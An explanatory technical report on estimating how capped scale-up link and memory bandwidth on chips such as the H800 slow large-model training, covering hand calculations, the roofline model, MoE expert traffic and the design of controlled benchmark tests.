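The assumption of equal shares is often wrong, because the amount of computation a program can run alongside each transfer usually doesn't grow when the link is slower. If that amount is 0.51 microseconds per token, it hides all of the H100's communication but leaves 0.64 microseconds exposed on the H800. The penalty is then 18%, which is higher than with no overlap. Software tuned to hide just the H100's communication can therefore perform poorly on an H800. The penalty reaches zero only when the program can run 1.15 microseconds of computation per token alongside its transfers.

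Overlap can't fully hide communication that takes longer than computation. According to *How to Think About GPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model by engineers at Google, this happens once the group is larger than the feed-forward width divided by the number of operations a chip can perform in the time its links move one byte. The feed-forward width is the size of the widest stage inside a layer, which is 28,672 in Llama 3 70B. The limit is therefore 13 chips for H100s and five for H800s. These limits assume arithmetic at full peak speed. At 70% of peak, the H800's limit rises to eight, where communication takes almost as long as computation.

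### A whole training step

A full step also includes pipeline transfers, the gradient all-reduce and the pipeline's idle time, all of which Li and colleagues add to the formula. If engineers split each model copy's batch into m pieces and send them through p stages, a chip is idle for (p − 1)/m times as long as it spends working on the pieces.

The earlier 512-chip example, with a model of Llama 3 70B's shape, has four stages and 32 sequences per copy. If each sequence is one piece and nothing overlaps, a step takes:

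| Seconds per step | H100 | H800 |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 4.97 | 4.97 |
| Tensor-parallel transfers | 1.34 | 3.01 |
| Pipeline transfers | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Pipeline idle time | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Gradient all-reduce | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Total | 7.08 | 8.91 |

The penalty is 26%. Idle time grows with the tensor-parallel transfers because chips at the far end of the pipeline wait for slower stages. This adds to the delay in seconds but hardly changes the percentage penalty, so a single layer without the pipeline is enough for a quick estimate.

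The gradient all-reduce and the pipeline transfers take the same time on both chips because they use the scale-out network. The all-reduce can still be a bottleneck if each chip has too few tokens to work on. How To Scale Your Model puts the threshold for H100s at about 2,500 tokens per chip per step, assuming perfect overlap, and the example has 8,192. In an MoE model, the threshold is multiplied by the ratio of total experts to active experts, so a model that activates 4 of 128 would need about 79,000 tokens per chip. Expert parallelism reduces this requirement because it leaves fewer copies of each expert to synchronize.

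Recomputation, in which chips repeat the forward pass, raises the penalty for the single layer from 16% to 18%. Li and colleagues count six all-reduces per layer with recomputation instead of four, so communication grows by half, while computation grows by only a third.

### When experts span servers

Most of an MoE model's traffic can go over the scale-out network, where a cap on the scale-up link has no effect. For example, Zhao and colleagues describe a DeepSeek-V3 layout with 256 experts on 64 chips in eight servers, with four experts on each chip and each token sent to eight experts. The model's width is 7,168, so at two bytes per value, one copy of a token's activations takes 14,336 bytes.

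Suppose first that the chips send a separate copy to every chosen expert and the experts are spread evenly. Of the eight copies, an average of seven go to other servers and nearly one goes to another chip in the same server. At 50 GB/s, the seven copies take 2.01 microseconds on the network. The traffic within the server takes 0.03 microseconds on an H100's link and 0.06 on an H800's.

DeepSeek's software instead sends one copy of each token to each server and forwards it from there over the scale-up link. It also restricts each token to four servers. On average, 3.5 of those are servers other than the token's own, so network time halves to 1.00 microsecond. The forwarding puts about seven copies on the scale-up link, which takes 0.22 microseconds at 450 GB/s and 0.50 microseconds at 200 GB/s.

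Calculating the penalty from these times also requires the computation time. At 70% of the 16-bit peak, DeepSeek-V3's 250 billion operations per token take 5.9 microseconds per layer. The table adds the time for four all-to-alls, assuming that no communication overlaps with computation. The last row is a hypothetical case in which one server has enough memory for all the experts.

| Where the copies go | Network time per all-to-all (µs) | Link time, H100 / H800 (µs) | Penalty, network then link | Penalty, both at once |
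|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy per expert, eight servers | 2.01 | 0.03 / 0.06 | 1% | 0% |
| One copy per server, up to four servers | 1.00 | 0.22 / 0.50 | 10% | 0% |
| All experts in one server | None | 0.22 / 0.50 | 16% | 16% |

When the network and the scale-up link transfer data at the same time, the slower one determines how long the transfer takes. If experts are spread across several servers, the network is the slower one on both chips. In DeepSeek's layout, the scale-up link would become the bottleneck only below 100 GB/s one way, half the H800's rate. But reducing network traffic makes the speed of the scale-up link matter more. The 10% penalty in the middle row comes from forwarding tokens over a slow link without overlapping the two transfers.

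Training here can be slow even if the penalty is low. With one copy per expert, the four all-to-alls take 8.0 microseconds on the network, longer than the computation takes. Even with perfect overlap, the chip would have to wait for the network, and an H100 would wait just as long as an H800.

An all-to-all takes much longer when it has to cross the network between servers. In Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, the outgoing all-to-all on H100s takes 661 microseconds among eight chips in one server and 4,626 microseconds, seven times as long, among 64 chips in several servers. On Nvidia's newer GB200, whose scale-up link can join 72 chips, going from eight to 64 chips raises the time only from 391 to 675 microseconds.

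Zhao and colleagues do a similar calculation by hand for inference. Two all-to-alls with 32 tokens per chip take 121 microseconds over 50 GB/s adapters, but would take 6.7 microseconds if a 900 GB/s link joined all the chips. For a model like this, a faster link inside an eight-chip server helps much less than a link that reaches more chips.

### Where the method goes wrong

The largest error usually comes from the bandwidth figure, because links rarely reach their rated speed. How To Scale Your Model reports that it is difficult to get more than 370 of the H100's 450 GB/s, and Zhao and colleagues get about 160 of the H800's 200 GB/s. With these achieved rates, the penalty for the layer of width 16,384 is 20%, compared with 16% at the rated speeds. Li and colleagues measured 174 GB/s between pairs of chips on their 200 GB/s servers, which would make the penalty 17%.

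Using a rated speed for one chip and an achieved speed for the other is worse, giving 13% or 23% depending on which chip gets the rated figure. Even a good source can have the rated speed wrong. *How To Scale Your Model* lists the H800 at 300 GB/s, whereas Zhao and colleagues, who trained on it, give 200 GB/s. The higher figure would cut the estimate to 6%.

Every transfer has a start-up delay, or latency, that doesn't depend on bandwidth and takes up most of the transfer time when messages are small. Li and colleagues needed messages of 128 MB to get full speed from their servers' links. In How To Scale Your Model, an all-reduce of 58 MB on H100s reached only about 150 GB/s, a third of the rated speed. If the extra time is the same fixed delay on both chips, transfers of that size take 1.4 times as long on the H800, rather than 2.25 times. The penalty for the example layer would then drop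 to 13%, although both chips would train more slowly. With sequences of 8,192 tokens, each all-reduce in that layer handles 268 MB, so latency should matter little. It matters more for narrow models, short sequences and transfers that engineers have split into pieces to overlap them with computation.

**Reduction inside the switch.** Recent Nvidia switches can add up the arrays, so each chip sends its data roughly once instead of twice. In theory this speeds up an eight-chip all-reduce by 75%, which would lower the 16% penalty to 10%. How To Scale Your Model reports a speedup of only about 30% in practice, which would lower the penalty to 13%. The feature doesn't speed up the all-to-alls of an MoE model, because they mainly deliver different data to different chips.

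Assuming that overlapped communication is free underestimates the penalty, because part of the chip has to manage the transfers. Zhao and colleagues set aside up to 20 of the H800's processor cores for this during training; an H100 has 132. Nvidia's engineers found that setting aside 20 cores made matrix multiplications roughly 20% less efficient.

The effect on the penalty depends on when the cores are unavailable for computation. If both chips reserve them for the whole step, they slow down equally and the penalty doesn't change. If the cores return to computation after each transfer, the H800 loses them for longer because its transfers take longer. In the example, a 20% loss during transfers would leave a penalty of about 4%, even with full overlap. With the 7.5% loss that Qi and colleagues measured during an all-reduce, the penalty would be about 1%.

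Despite these problems, the method can predict step times well if its inputs are measured. Li and colleagues first measured the achieved bandwidth and the speed of the matrix arithmetic; these measurements require only a few chips. They then compared their formula's predictions with real runs of models from 1.5 to 145 billion parameters, on three types of chip, and report about 95% accuracy. For a small MoE model, the error was 8–10%.

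A 5% error in step time is nearly a third of a 16% penalty. Much of the error cancels if the same mistake affects both chips, such as overestimating the speed of matrix arithmetic. An error in one chip's bandwidth or overlap doesn't cancel, so those inputs are the most worth measuring on both chips.

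## Calculating the cost of slower memory

Slow memory can delay the computation itself, whereas a slow link delays only the transfers between chips. A chip reads the inputs of each calculation from its own memory and writes the results back, so the calculation can't finish until the data has moved. Estimating the penalty requires knowing how much of a training step the chip spends waiting for memory.

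### The roofline model

The arithmetic intensity of a calculation is the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, apply it in the roofline model, which gives an upper limit on a chip's speed:

operations per second = the smaller of peak arithmetic rate and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

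The two limits are equal when the intensity equals the peak arithmetic rate divided by the memory bandwidth. An H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations and moves up to 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so its ratio is 295 operations per byte. A calculation with a lower intensity is memory-limited, so halving the memory bandwidth doubles its running time. A calculation with a higher intensity is limited by the speed of the arithmetic units.

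Multiplying two square matrices with n rows and n columns takes 2 × n³ operations. In BF16, a 16-bit number format, the chip reads two matrices and writes one, which moves 6 × n² bytes. The intensity is therefore n/3 operations per byte, which exceeds the H100's ratio of compute to memory bandwidth once n is above roughly 900.

| Chip | Operations per byte of memory traffic | Smallest square product that can run at full speed |
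|---|---|---|
| H100 and H800 | 295 | 890 |
| H200 | 206 | 620 |
| A100 | 156 | 470 |
| H20 | 37 | 110 |

Matrices in large training runs are usually well above these sizes. *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, lists four matrix shapes from Meta's training of its 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Their intensities range from about 860 to 3,100 operations per byte, three to ten times the H100's ratio. In tests on these four shapes and a square one, the H100 and the H200 both reached roughly 720 TFLOPS, so the H200's faster memory made no difference.

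The corner between the two limits is less sharp in practice. *How to keep pushing ML accelerator performance?* (Verhelst, Benini and Verma, 2025) points out that the model assumes the chip can overlap memory transfers with arithmetic. Without full overlap, memory speed has some effect even on calculations above the ratio. The corner also moves when the ratio is calculated from achieved rates. At 720 TFLOPS and 90% of the rated bandwidth, the H100's ratio is about 240.

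### Which calculations are memory-limited

Normalization rescales each token's activations, and activation functions apply a simple formula to each number. Both read and write every value but perform only a few operations on it, so their intensity is around 1. At that intensity, an H100 can't exceed 3.35 TFLOPS, or 0.3% of its peak. *Chronicals* (2026) gives an intensity of 0.375 for cross-entropy, which compares the model's predictions with the actual text.

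Attention is memory-limited when sequences are short. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (Anthony, Tokpanov et al., 2025) describes training an MoE model on AMD's MI300X chips. It reports that attention remains memory-limited until sequences reach 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, even with software designed to reduce its memory traffic.

The optimizer's update is also memory-limited, but it happens only once per step. AdamW, a widely used optimizer, reads and writes about 30 bytes per parameter. In the earlier 512-chip example, each H100 holds 2.2 billion parameters, so the update takes about 20 milliseconds of a seven-second step. With a smaller batch, it would take a larger share of the step. Anthony and colleagues used a newer optimizer, Muon, which took a noticeable part of their step, but much of its work is matrix multiplication.

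MoE models add more memory traffic, partly through token routing, which sorts the tokens by expert and later restores their order. This work is almost entirely copying. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that routing and sorting take about 9% of a layer's time, even after optimization.

The other is the experts' own matrix multiplications, which can be too small to keep the arithmetic units busy. When M tokens pass through a matrix of K × N weights in BF16, the intensity is

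1 / (1/M + 1/K + 1/N)

The arithmetic intensity is always less than M, the number of tokens, because the chip has to read all the weights however few tokens use them. Nvidia's engineers estimate that each DeepSeek-V3 expert processes about 128 tokens at a time. With expert matrices of 7,168 by 2,048, the intensity is 118, so an H100 can reach at most 40% of its peak arithmetic rate and an H200 58%. An expert would need about 360 tokens for its intensity to exceed the H100's ratio of peak arithmetic rate to memory bandwidth. FP8 hardly changes this number of tokens, because it roughly doubles both the intensity and the peak arithmetic rate.

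Anthony and colleagues' model is closer to the limit. They tuned their software for about 256 tokens per expert and matrices of 2,048 by 4,096, which gives an intensity of 216, compared with the MI300X's ratio of 247.

### Memory's share of a training step

Most training operations may be memory-limited by count, as *Chronicals* describes them, but matrix multiplications take up a far larger share of the time than of the operation count. In Nvidia's measurements, they account for about 70% of execution time in Llama-3 405B, a dense model, and under 50% in DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model.

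The other 30% or 50% includes exposed communication and delay while the host computer launches the next calculation, so it should not all be counted as memory time. Nvidia's engineers sped up DeepSeek-V3 training on GB200s by 10% by recording sequences of calculations that the chip could replay with little help from the host. Faster memory would not have removed that delay. Conversely, small expert multiplications count as matrix time even when they are memory-limited.

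A hand count gives a rough minimum for the memory-limited share. The count covers one layer of Llama 3 70B and assumes that the software fuses neighbouring calculations, so that intermediate results stay on the chip. Outside the matrix multiplications and attention, the forward pass reads and writes about 170,000 numbers per token, and the backward pass about 230,000. An H100 can move these 400,000 numbers, at two bytes each, in 0.24 microseconds. The layer's matrix multiplications take 7.4 microseconds per token at 70% of peak, so the memory-limited share is about 3%. Splitting the layer over eight chips doesn't change this share unless every chip repeats the full normalization, which raises it to about 10%.

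Measured shares can be much higher. *DWDP* (2026), a paper on inference with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, reports that memory-limited calculations take up 18.2% of prompt-processing time. Prompt processing resembles the forward pass of training, so a share near 20% is plausible for an MoE model.

Faster arithmetic increases the share of training time spent on memory-limited calculations. According to Nvidia's engineers, FP8 speeds up large MoE training by 10–25%. If those calculations take as long as before, a 20% share rises to 22–25%.

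### From the share to the penalty

Suppose that a share m of the full chip's step is memory-limited and that the cap divides memory bandwidth by k. The memory-limited part takes k times as long and the rest takes the same time, so

penalty = m × (k − 1)

With m = 0.2, halving the bandwidth increases training time by 20%. Reducing the bandwidth from the H200's 4.8 TB/s to the H100's 3.35 TB/s (k = 1.43) increases it by 9%.

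The memory-limited share of step time has to come from the full chip. In the halving example, memory-limited work takes up 33% of the capped chip's longer step, and using that figure in the formula would overestimate the penalty by two-thirds.

The formula underestimates the effect of large bandwidth cuts, because calculations limited by arithmetic speed on the full chip can become limited by memory on the capped one. Halving the H200's bandwidth raises its ratio of arithmetic speed to bandwidth from 206 to 412 operations per byte. A matrix multiplication that performs 300 operations per byte would then slow down, even though m does not include it.

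The memory-limited share also depends on the chip. *Scaling Intelligence* (Tithi, Abuhatzera et al., 2025) simulates future chips with more than four times the H100's arithmetic throughput and varies their memory bandwidth from 3 to 48 TB/s. The 16-fold increase made training more than four times as fast for an MoE model with 1.8 trillion parameters, and 2.6 times as fast for GPT-3, which has no experts. By the formula, the memory-limited share at 48 TB/s is over 20% for the MoE model and 11% for GPT-3. At 3 TB/s, about the H100's bandwidth, the MoE model's share exceeds 80%. A share measured on today's chips would therefore be far too low for a chip with much faster arithmetic and the same memory bandwidth.

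Link and memory caps also interact, because data sent over a link is read from one chip's memory and written to another's. *DWDP* calculates that link traffic can use up to 22.5% of a Blackwell chip's memory bandwidth. The same calculation gives a maximum of 27% for the H100 and 12% for the H800, although the H800's transfers last longer. In *DWDP*'s tests, the group of mostly memory-limited operations took 17.6% longer when they overlapped with transfers.

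### Testing the formula on the H100 and H200

The H100 and H200 have the same rated arithmetic speed and the same links, but the standard H200 has 43% more memory bandwidth. If bandwidth were the only difference, the H200 could be at most 43% faster, and dividing its actual gain in speed by 43% would give m.

MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark, measures how long a system takes to train a model to a fixed quality. In its 4.0 round in 2024, Nvidia fine-tuned Llama 2 70B in just over 28 minutes on eight H100s and in 24.7 minutes on eight H200s, a speedup of 14%. On a graph neural network, which learns from the connections between items, the speedup was 47%.

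*AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) comes from a German university computing centre that has an unusual version of the H100. This chip's memory bandwidth is 2.4 TB/s, exactly half the H200's, so the gain equals m. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) describes a similar pair of chips as nearly identical apart from their memory. The first four results in the table are from *AI Application Benchmarking*, with each chip limited to 700 watts, and the last two are from Nvidia.

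| Training test | H100 memory bandwidth (TB/s) | H200's gain in speed | Implied m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, continued pre-training | 2.4 | 13% | 13% |
| ViT-L/16, image classification | 2.4 | 17% | 17% |
| Stable Diffusion v2, image generation | 2.4 | 32% | 32% |
| ResNet-50, image classification | 2.4 | 45% | 45% |
| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuning | 3.35 | 14% | 32% |
| Graph neural network | 3.35 | 47% | 109% |

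A share of 109% is impossible, so something other than bandwidth must have contributed to the graph network result. The most obvious candidate is the H200's larger memory, which may have raised the other results too.

Another reason the 32% for Llama 2 70B is a poor guide to pre-training is that the test uses LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The chip therefore skips computing the gradients for the frozen weights, which is about a third of the usual matrix arithmetic, but still does most of the memory-limited work.

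The Llama 3 8B test is the closest of the six to ordinary pre-training. The H100 processed 30,271 tokens per second and the H200 34,107, a gain of 13%. *AI Application Benchmarking* reports these as per-chip figures, but at six operations per parameter per token, the H200 would have needed about 1,640 TFLOPS, well above its 16-bit peak. They are more likely totals for the four-chip server, which would put the H200's MFU at a normal 42%. The gain would be the same either way.

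A hand count for this model on an H200 gives a memory-limited share of about 4%, a third of the measured value. Less thorough fusion could explain part of the difference. The comparison between the H200 and the H100 also has two opposing biases. Each chip used the largest batch that ran reliably, which favours the H200 because it has more memory (141 GB against 94 GB). But at 700 watts the H200's clock speed was still rising with power, while the H100's had nearly levelled off, so a higher power limit might have increased the H200's lead.

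A power limit can even make the chip with less memory bandwidth train faster. With both chips limited to 400 watts, the H100 trained the model 12% faster than the H200, despite having half the memory bandwidth. A bandwidth test should therefore record clock speeds.

Patel and colleagues also found that the H200 trained Llama 3 8B in FP8 faster than the H100 did. They describe extra memory bandwidth as "very useful" in inference but only "sometimes useful" in training, which is more consistent with a share of around 10% than with one of 30% or more.

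### Separating bandwidth from capacity

The H200 has 141 GB of memory, compared with 80 GB on the standard H100, and the extra capacity can speed up training even if the extra bandwidth goes unused. Engineers can process larger batches, which makes the matrix multiplications larger. They can also split the model over fewer chips and keep activations they would otherwise recompute.

These effects can outweigh bandwidth. Tithi and colleagues simulated the 1.8-trillion-parameter model on 512 chips with different memory capacities. With 80 GB per chip, the model needed 16-way tensor parallelism, and the communication from splitting layers and experts took 79% of the run. With 640 GB, that share fell to 1.6%. They also estimated that avoiding full recomputation saves about 30%.

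Engineers can isolate the effect of bandwidth by running both chips with the same batch size, model partitioning and recomputation settings, all chosen to fit the smaller memory. A second run that lets the chip with more memory use all of it then shows what capacity adds. None of the six results in the table separates bandwidth from capacity, so the implied shares are better read as the combined effect of both.

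Some restricted chips have both less memory bandwidth and less capacity, because each stack of HBM supplies both. If a maker can obtain only half as many stacks for each chip, the chip loses half of both, and the formula would cover only part of the penalty.

Reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of training compute, and it depends on memory bandwidth more than pre-training does because it includes text generation. Patel and Singh explain that for every new token, the chip rereads the weights and stored data on earlier tokens. The effect of bandwidth varies by workload. In a simulation of inference, *ServeTwin* (2026) found that 40% more memory bandwidth raised throughput by 24% on one workload but had little effect on another.

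## Measuring the penalty in controlled tests

In a controlled test, engineers slow one link on a working cluster and time the same training job before and after. The test avoids having to assume how much communication overlaps with computation, an assumption that heavily affects the result of a hand calculation. Many published comparisons change the chip, the software or the number of chips as well as the link speed, so it takes some work to find out how much of the difference comes from the link.

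### Designing a fair test

The test starts with a job that runs well at full bandwidth. Engineers keep the model, sequence length, number format, tokens per step and number of chips the same, and reduce the bandwidth of only one link. This is easy for the scale-out network, because software can limit the rate of a network card. The speed of the scale-up link is usually fixed in the product, so testing it generally requires two versions of the same chip in otherwise identical servers.

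The number of chips has to stay fixed because a job loses efficiency as it spreads out, even with full-speed links. *MegaScale-MoE* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteDance's training of a 352-billion-parameter MoE model on H800s with 720 sequences per step. Going from 240 to 1,440 chips lowered MFU from 32.5% to 27.9%, which adds 16% to the chip-hours. The paper attributes the loss to pipeline idle time, since each pipeline had fewer pieces of the batch to process.

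The number format matters too. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) gives results for Llama 3 70B on 64 and on 2,048 H100s, with the batch size growing in proportion to the number of GPUs. From the smaller cluster to the larger, MFU fell from 54.5% to 53.7% in 16-bit training and from 38.1% to 35.5% in FP8. The hand calculation also gave a higher penalty for FP8. A penalty measured in 16-bit training may therefore be too low for an FP8 run.

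To get both the unadapted and the adapted penalty, engineers need four throughput measurements:

| | Full link | Capped link |
|---|---|---|
| Settings tuned for the full link | A | B |
| Settings tuned for the capped link | C | D |

The unadapted penalty is A/B − 1, and the adapted penalty is A/D − 1. If measurement C is higher than A, the search for the best full-speed settings stopped too early, and both calculated penalties are too low.

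The search should cover every way of splitting the job, along with the size of the pieces in the pipeline and the amount of recomputation. Both sides need the same effort. *CCL-Bench 1.0*, a benchmark from Cornell University, shows how much is at stake. Its developers had a language model propose settings for training Llama 3.1 8B on 16 A100s, run them and revise them over 15 rounds. They did this separately for two training frameworks, TorchTitan and Nvidia's Megatron-LM:

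| Framework | Settings | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| TorchTitan | Its own best: no tensor parallelism, 4 copies, 4 pipeline stages | 1.50 s |
| Megatron-LM | TorchTitan's best | 1.3 s |
| Megatron-LM | Its own best: 4-way tensor parallelism, 1 copy, 4 pipeline stages | 0.44 s |

The two frameworks differ by a factor of 3.4 at their best settings on identical hardware. The search cut the step time by a factor of up to 8 in TorchTitan and up to 19 in Megatron-LM. Going from the H100's link to the H800's can't make a step more than 2.25 times as long, so uneven tuning could easily hide the whole penalty or reverse its sign.

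An old baseline causes the same problem. Patel and Nishball's article also tracks the training of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the same 128 H100s through successive versions of Nvidia's software. MFU rose from 34% in January 2024 to 54% in December. A capped chip tested with the December software would look faster than a full chip tested in January unless its penalty was close to 60%.

Engineers should also check the speed of every link before they start timing. Kim, Satchanov and colleagues (2026), in *TRANSIT*, trained Meta's Llama 4 Scout on 64 H100s in 16 servers and slowed one server's network cards from 400 to 100 gigabits per second. The whole job's throughput fell by half because the other 15 servers had to wait for the slow one at every exchange. One badly configured server can therefore look like a cap on the entire cluster, and if the fault is in the baseline run, it hides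 the penalty.

The share of communication that overlaps with computation is a poor substitute for throughput. In one set of *CCL-Bench 1.0* runs on eight GPUs, dividing an MoE model's experts among four GPUs instead of eight increased the overlap but made steps take longer. The four-way split put two copies of each expert across the eight GPUs, which had to exchange more weights and gradients as a result. Much of the added traffic overlapped with computation, but not enough to offset its volume.

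*CCL-Bench 1.0* calls for contributors to run five warm-up steps and at least five timed steps. This is enough to average out small differences between steps, but a single run can't show how much results vary between runs. Testing for a small penalty therefore requires several complete runs at each link speed.

### Slowing the network between servers

The main experiment in *TRANSIT* is the closest to this design of those discussed here. The TRANSIT system lets engineers train on fewer chips by moving part of the training state to the host computers' memory. To see how this affects a job's sensitivity to network speed, Kim and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B with every network card at 400 gigabits per second (50 GB/s) and again at 100 (12.5 GB/s).

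The tests used two ways of splitting the model across chips. One was full sharding, in which each chip stores a slice of the weights and gathers the rest as needed. The other combined tensor parallelism among the four chips in each server with sharding between servers.

| Way of splitting | Chips | Throughput at 400 divided by throughput at 100 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully sharded | 24 | 1.5 | 50% |
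| Fully sharded | 8 | 1.3 | 30% |
| Sharded and tensor | 16 | 2.4 | 140% |
| Sharded and tensor | 8 | 1.5 | 50% |

With a quarter of the bandwidth, the highest possible penalty is 300%. The combined version on 16 chips has almost half that penalty. A likely reason is that the four chips in a server work on one sequence together each time the weights are gathered, whereas in the fully sharded version each chip has its own sequence. The server needs about as much data from the network in both cases, but the combined version has only a quarter as much computation to overlap with the transfer. The two versions also used different batch sizes, 48 and 240 sequences, so splitting the work on each sequence may not explain the whole difference.

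Using fewer chips reduces the penalty partly because it reduces the traffic. With four servers, each one holds a quarter of the weights and fetches the other three-quarters. With two, each fetches half, which is a third less. Kim and colleagues measured the same 33% reduction with the counters on the network cards.

The chip count isn't the only thing that changed, though. The 8-chip runs also relied on host memory, which the 16-chip run didn't need. For the combined version, the paper gives throughput at 100 gigabits, and multiplying by the ratios gives approximate figures at 400:

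| TFLOPS per chip | 400 gigabits | 100 gigabits |
|---|---|---|
| 16 chips, own memory only | 269 | 112 |
| 8 chips, with host memory | 242 | 161 |

For the same amount of work, the slower network adds about 60% less time on 8 chips than on 16, a larger drop than expected from a one-third cut in traffic. Some of the remaining transfers may have run while the chips were waiting for host memory, in which case this new bottleneck is hiding some of the network delay. A 16-chip run with the same use of host memory would separate this effect from that of the reduced traffic.

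The table also provides a partial version of the four-measurement test if the 8-chip set-up is treated as the adaptation to the slower network. Measured in chip-hours, the penalty is 140% without the adaptation and 67% (269/161 − 1) with it. But a job takes 39% longer to finish on eight chips at 161 TFLOPS each than on 16 at 112. The adaptation therefore helps an organization with several jobs to run side by side, but not one that wants a single model as soon as possible.

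Measurements at two network speeds are too few to show how much a milder cap would slow training. Quartering the 16-chip job's bandwidth to 100 gigabits per second made each step 2.4 times as long. If none of the transfers overlapped with computation, they took 47% of the step at full speed, and halving the bandwidth would lengthen the step by 47%. If all of them overlapped, they took 60% of the step at full speed. Halving the bandwidth would then stretch them to 1.2 times the original step, a penalty of only 20%. Both cases fit the measured ratio, so a third measurement at 200 gigabits per second would be more useful than a more precise one at 100.

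### A small penalty and a noisy test

Researchers at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre tested the effect of halving bandwidth in *Memory and Bandwidth are All You Need for Fully Sharded Data Parallel*. They ran the same jobs on their 200- and 100-gigabit A100 clusters, both with four chips per server. They used full sharding with full recomputation and the same batch sizes on both clusters, so the results are closest to unadapted penalties. They concluded that doubling the bandwidth could raise training efficiency by 9% for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

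The paper's throughput tables give a more uneven picture. These are the penalties for sequences of 512 tokens:

| Parameters | 4 chips (one server) | 8 chips | 16 chips | 32 chips | 64 chips | 128 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 0% | 5% |
| 7 billion | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 1% | 3% |
| 13 billion | | 12% | 1% | 7% | 1% | 3% |
| 30 billion | | | | 6% | 1% | 4% |
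| 65 billion | | | | | 45% | 3% |

The four-chip jobs serve as a control because they fit in one server and send nothing over the network. The two clusters should perform identically on them, and they do. At 32 chips, all four models lose 6–7% on the slower cluster, although three of them lose at most 1% at both 16 and 64 chips. Bandwidth alone wouldn't produce that pattern. Congestion or a slow server during those runs might, and repeated runs would have shown whether the loss was real.

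The two large penalties are more plausibly effects of bandwidth. The 65-billion-parameter model had a 45% penalty on 64 chips, where it left so little free memory that each chip processed only 3,072 tokens per step. On 128 chips, each processed 5,632 tokens and the penalty was 3%. Similarly, the 13-billion-parameter model's penalty fell from 12% on 8 chips, with 3,584 tokens per chip, to 1% on 16 chips, with 12,288. As with the gradient all-reduce, a chip with few tokens has little computation to overlap with the transfer.

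Memory capacity can therefore make up for a slow network. The paper's formula for the highest possible utilization under full sharding multiplies network bandwidth by free memory, so halving one and doubling the other leaves the limit unchanged. A test that caps network bandwidth on chips with 40 GB of memory will tend to overstate the penalty for chips that have 80 GB but compute no faster.

The control fails at longer sequence lengths. With sequences of 2,048 tokens, the 1.3-billion-parameter model was 19% slower on the 100-gigabit cluster and the 7-billion-parameter model was 9% slower. With the longest sequences that fitted in memory, the gaps were 6% and 5%. The network can't have caused these gaps, because each run used a single server. Memory use differed between the clusters in these runs, which suggests that some software setting also differed.

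For the 7-billion-parameter model with the longest sequences, the gap on two or more servers ranged from 4% to 12%, so the 5% gap on one server could account for much of it. The 9% in the paper's conclusion probably includes some of this unrelated difference.

Inefficient software can make the penalty from a bandwidth cap look smaller, even when both clusters use the same settings. In one comparison, the researchers trained the 13-billion-parameter model on eight chips with sequences of 10,240 tokens. The penalty was 7% normally and 5% when the program cleared its unused memory at every step. Clearing memory takes time on both clusters, so the network delay becomes a smaller share of a longer step.

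### Replaying a run with faster links

Researchers can simulate different bandwidths without changing the hardware by recording a real run and recalculating its transfer times. *CCL-Bench 1.0* does this with traces, which log when each calculation and transfer started and ended on every chip. The network simulator Astra-Sim keeps the measured calculation times and calculates new transfer times for a different link. The benchmark then reports the share of step time saved by doubling a link's bandwidth.

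These savings have to be converted before they can be compared with the penalties above. If doubling the bandwidth saves a share u of the step, the slower link makes the step longer by a fraction 1/(1 − u) − 1 relative to the faster one. The largest saving from a faster scale-out network on the A100 cluster was 28.7%, which corresponds to a penalty of 40%. For two larger training jobs, on 128 and 256 GPUs, the reported savings were under 4%.

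Connecting eight chips with the scale-up link instead of four helped some jobs far more. It cut step time by 53.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and 46.7% for a 16-billion-parameter MoE model by moving traffic from the network to the faster link. But these jobs were far from efficient to begin with. The Llama job processed only four sequences of 512 tokens per step, and its A100 runs averaged an MFU of 4.9%. A production run with much larger batches would have more computation to overlap with its transfers.

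In the benchmark, doubling the bandwidth between Google's TPUs saved a larger share of the step than doubling the A100s' scale-up bandwidth did, up to 23 times as large in training and up to about 100 times as large in inference. These ratios are large mainly because the A100s gained so little. If doubling the A100's link saves 0.5% of a step, a saving of 11.5% on a TPU is 23 times as large. The TPUs tested, v6e models, start with 100 GB/s one way, compared with the A100's 300 GB/s, and each connects directly only to its neighbours in a grid. Speeding up a link that is already fast enough for the job saves little time, so the ratios can't be applied to other chips or starting speeds.

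Replay has its own limitations. The simulator holds calculation times fixed, so it misses any change in how much transfers and calculations slow each other down. It also preserves idle gaps from the original run. If some of those gaps came from waiting for another chip's data, the true benefit of a faster link is larger than the estimate. The result is an unadapted penalty, because no one searches for new settings at the simulated speed.

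### Keeping expert traffic off the network

Nvidia's figures suggest that MoE training spends a smaller share of its time on communication when the scale-up link reaches far more chips. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* estimates how much of DeepSeek-V3's training time all-to-all transfers take when the experts are spread over 64 chips, before any optimization. The share is about 20% on GB200s, where one scale-up link domain joins 72 chips, and 40–60% on H100s, where the 64 chips occupy eight servers and much of the traffic has to cross the network.

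Comparing the communication shares directly gives a misleading penalty because the GB200 is also much faster at arithmetic. A share of 50% instead of 20% would make the H100's step 60% longer only if the rest of the step took equally long on both chips. The GB200 finishes its calculations sooner, so communication takes up a larger share of its step than it would on an H100 with the same links.

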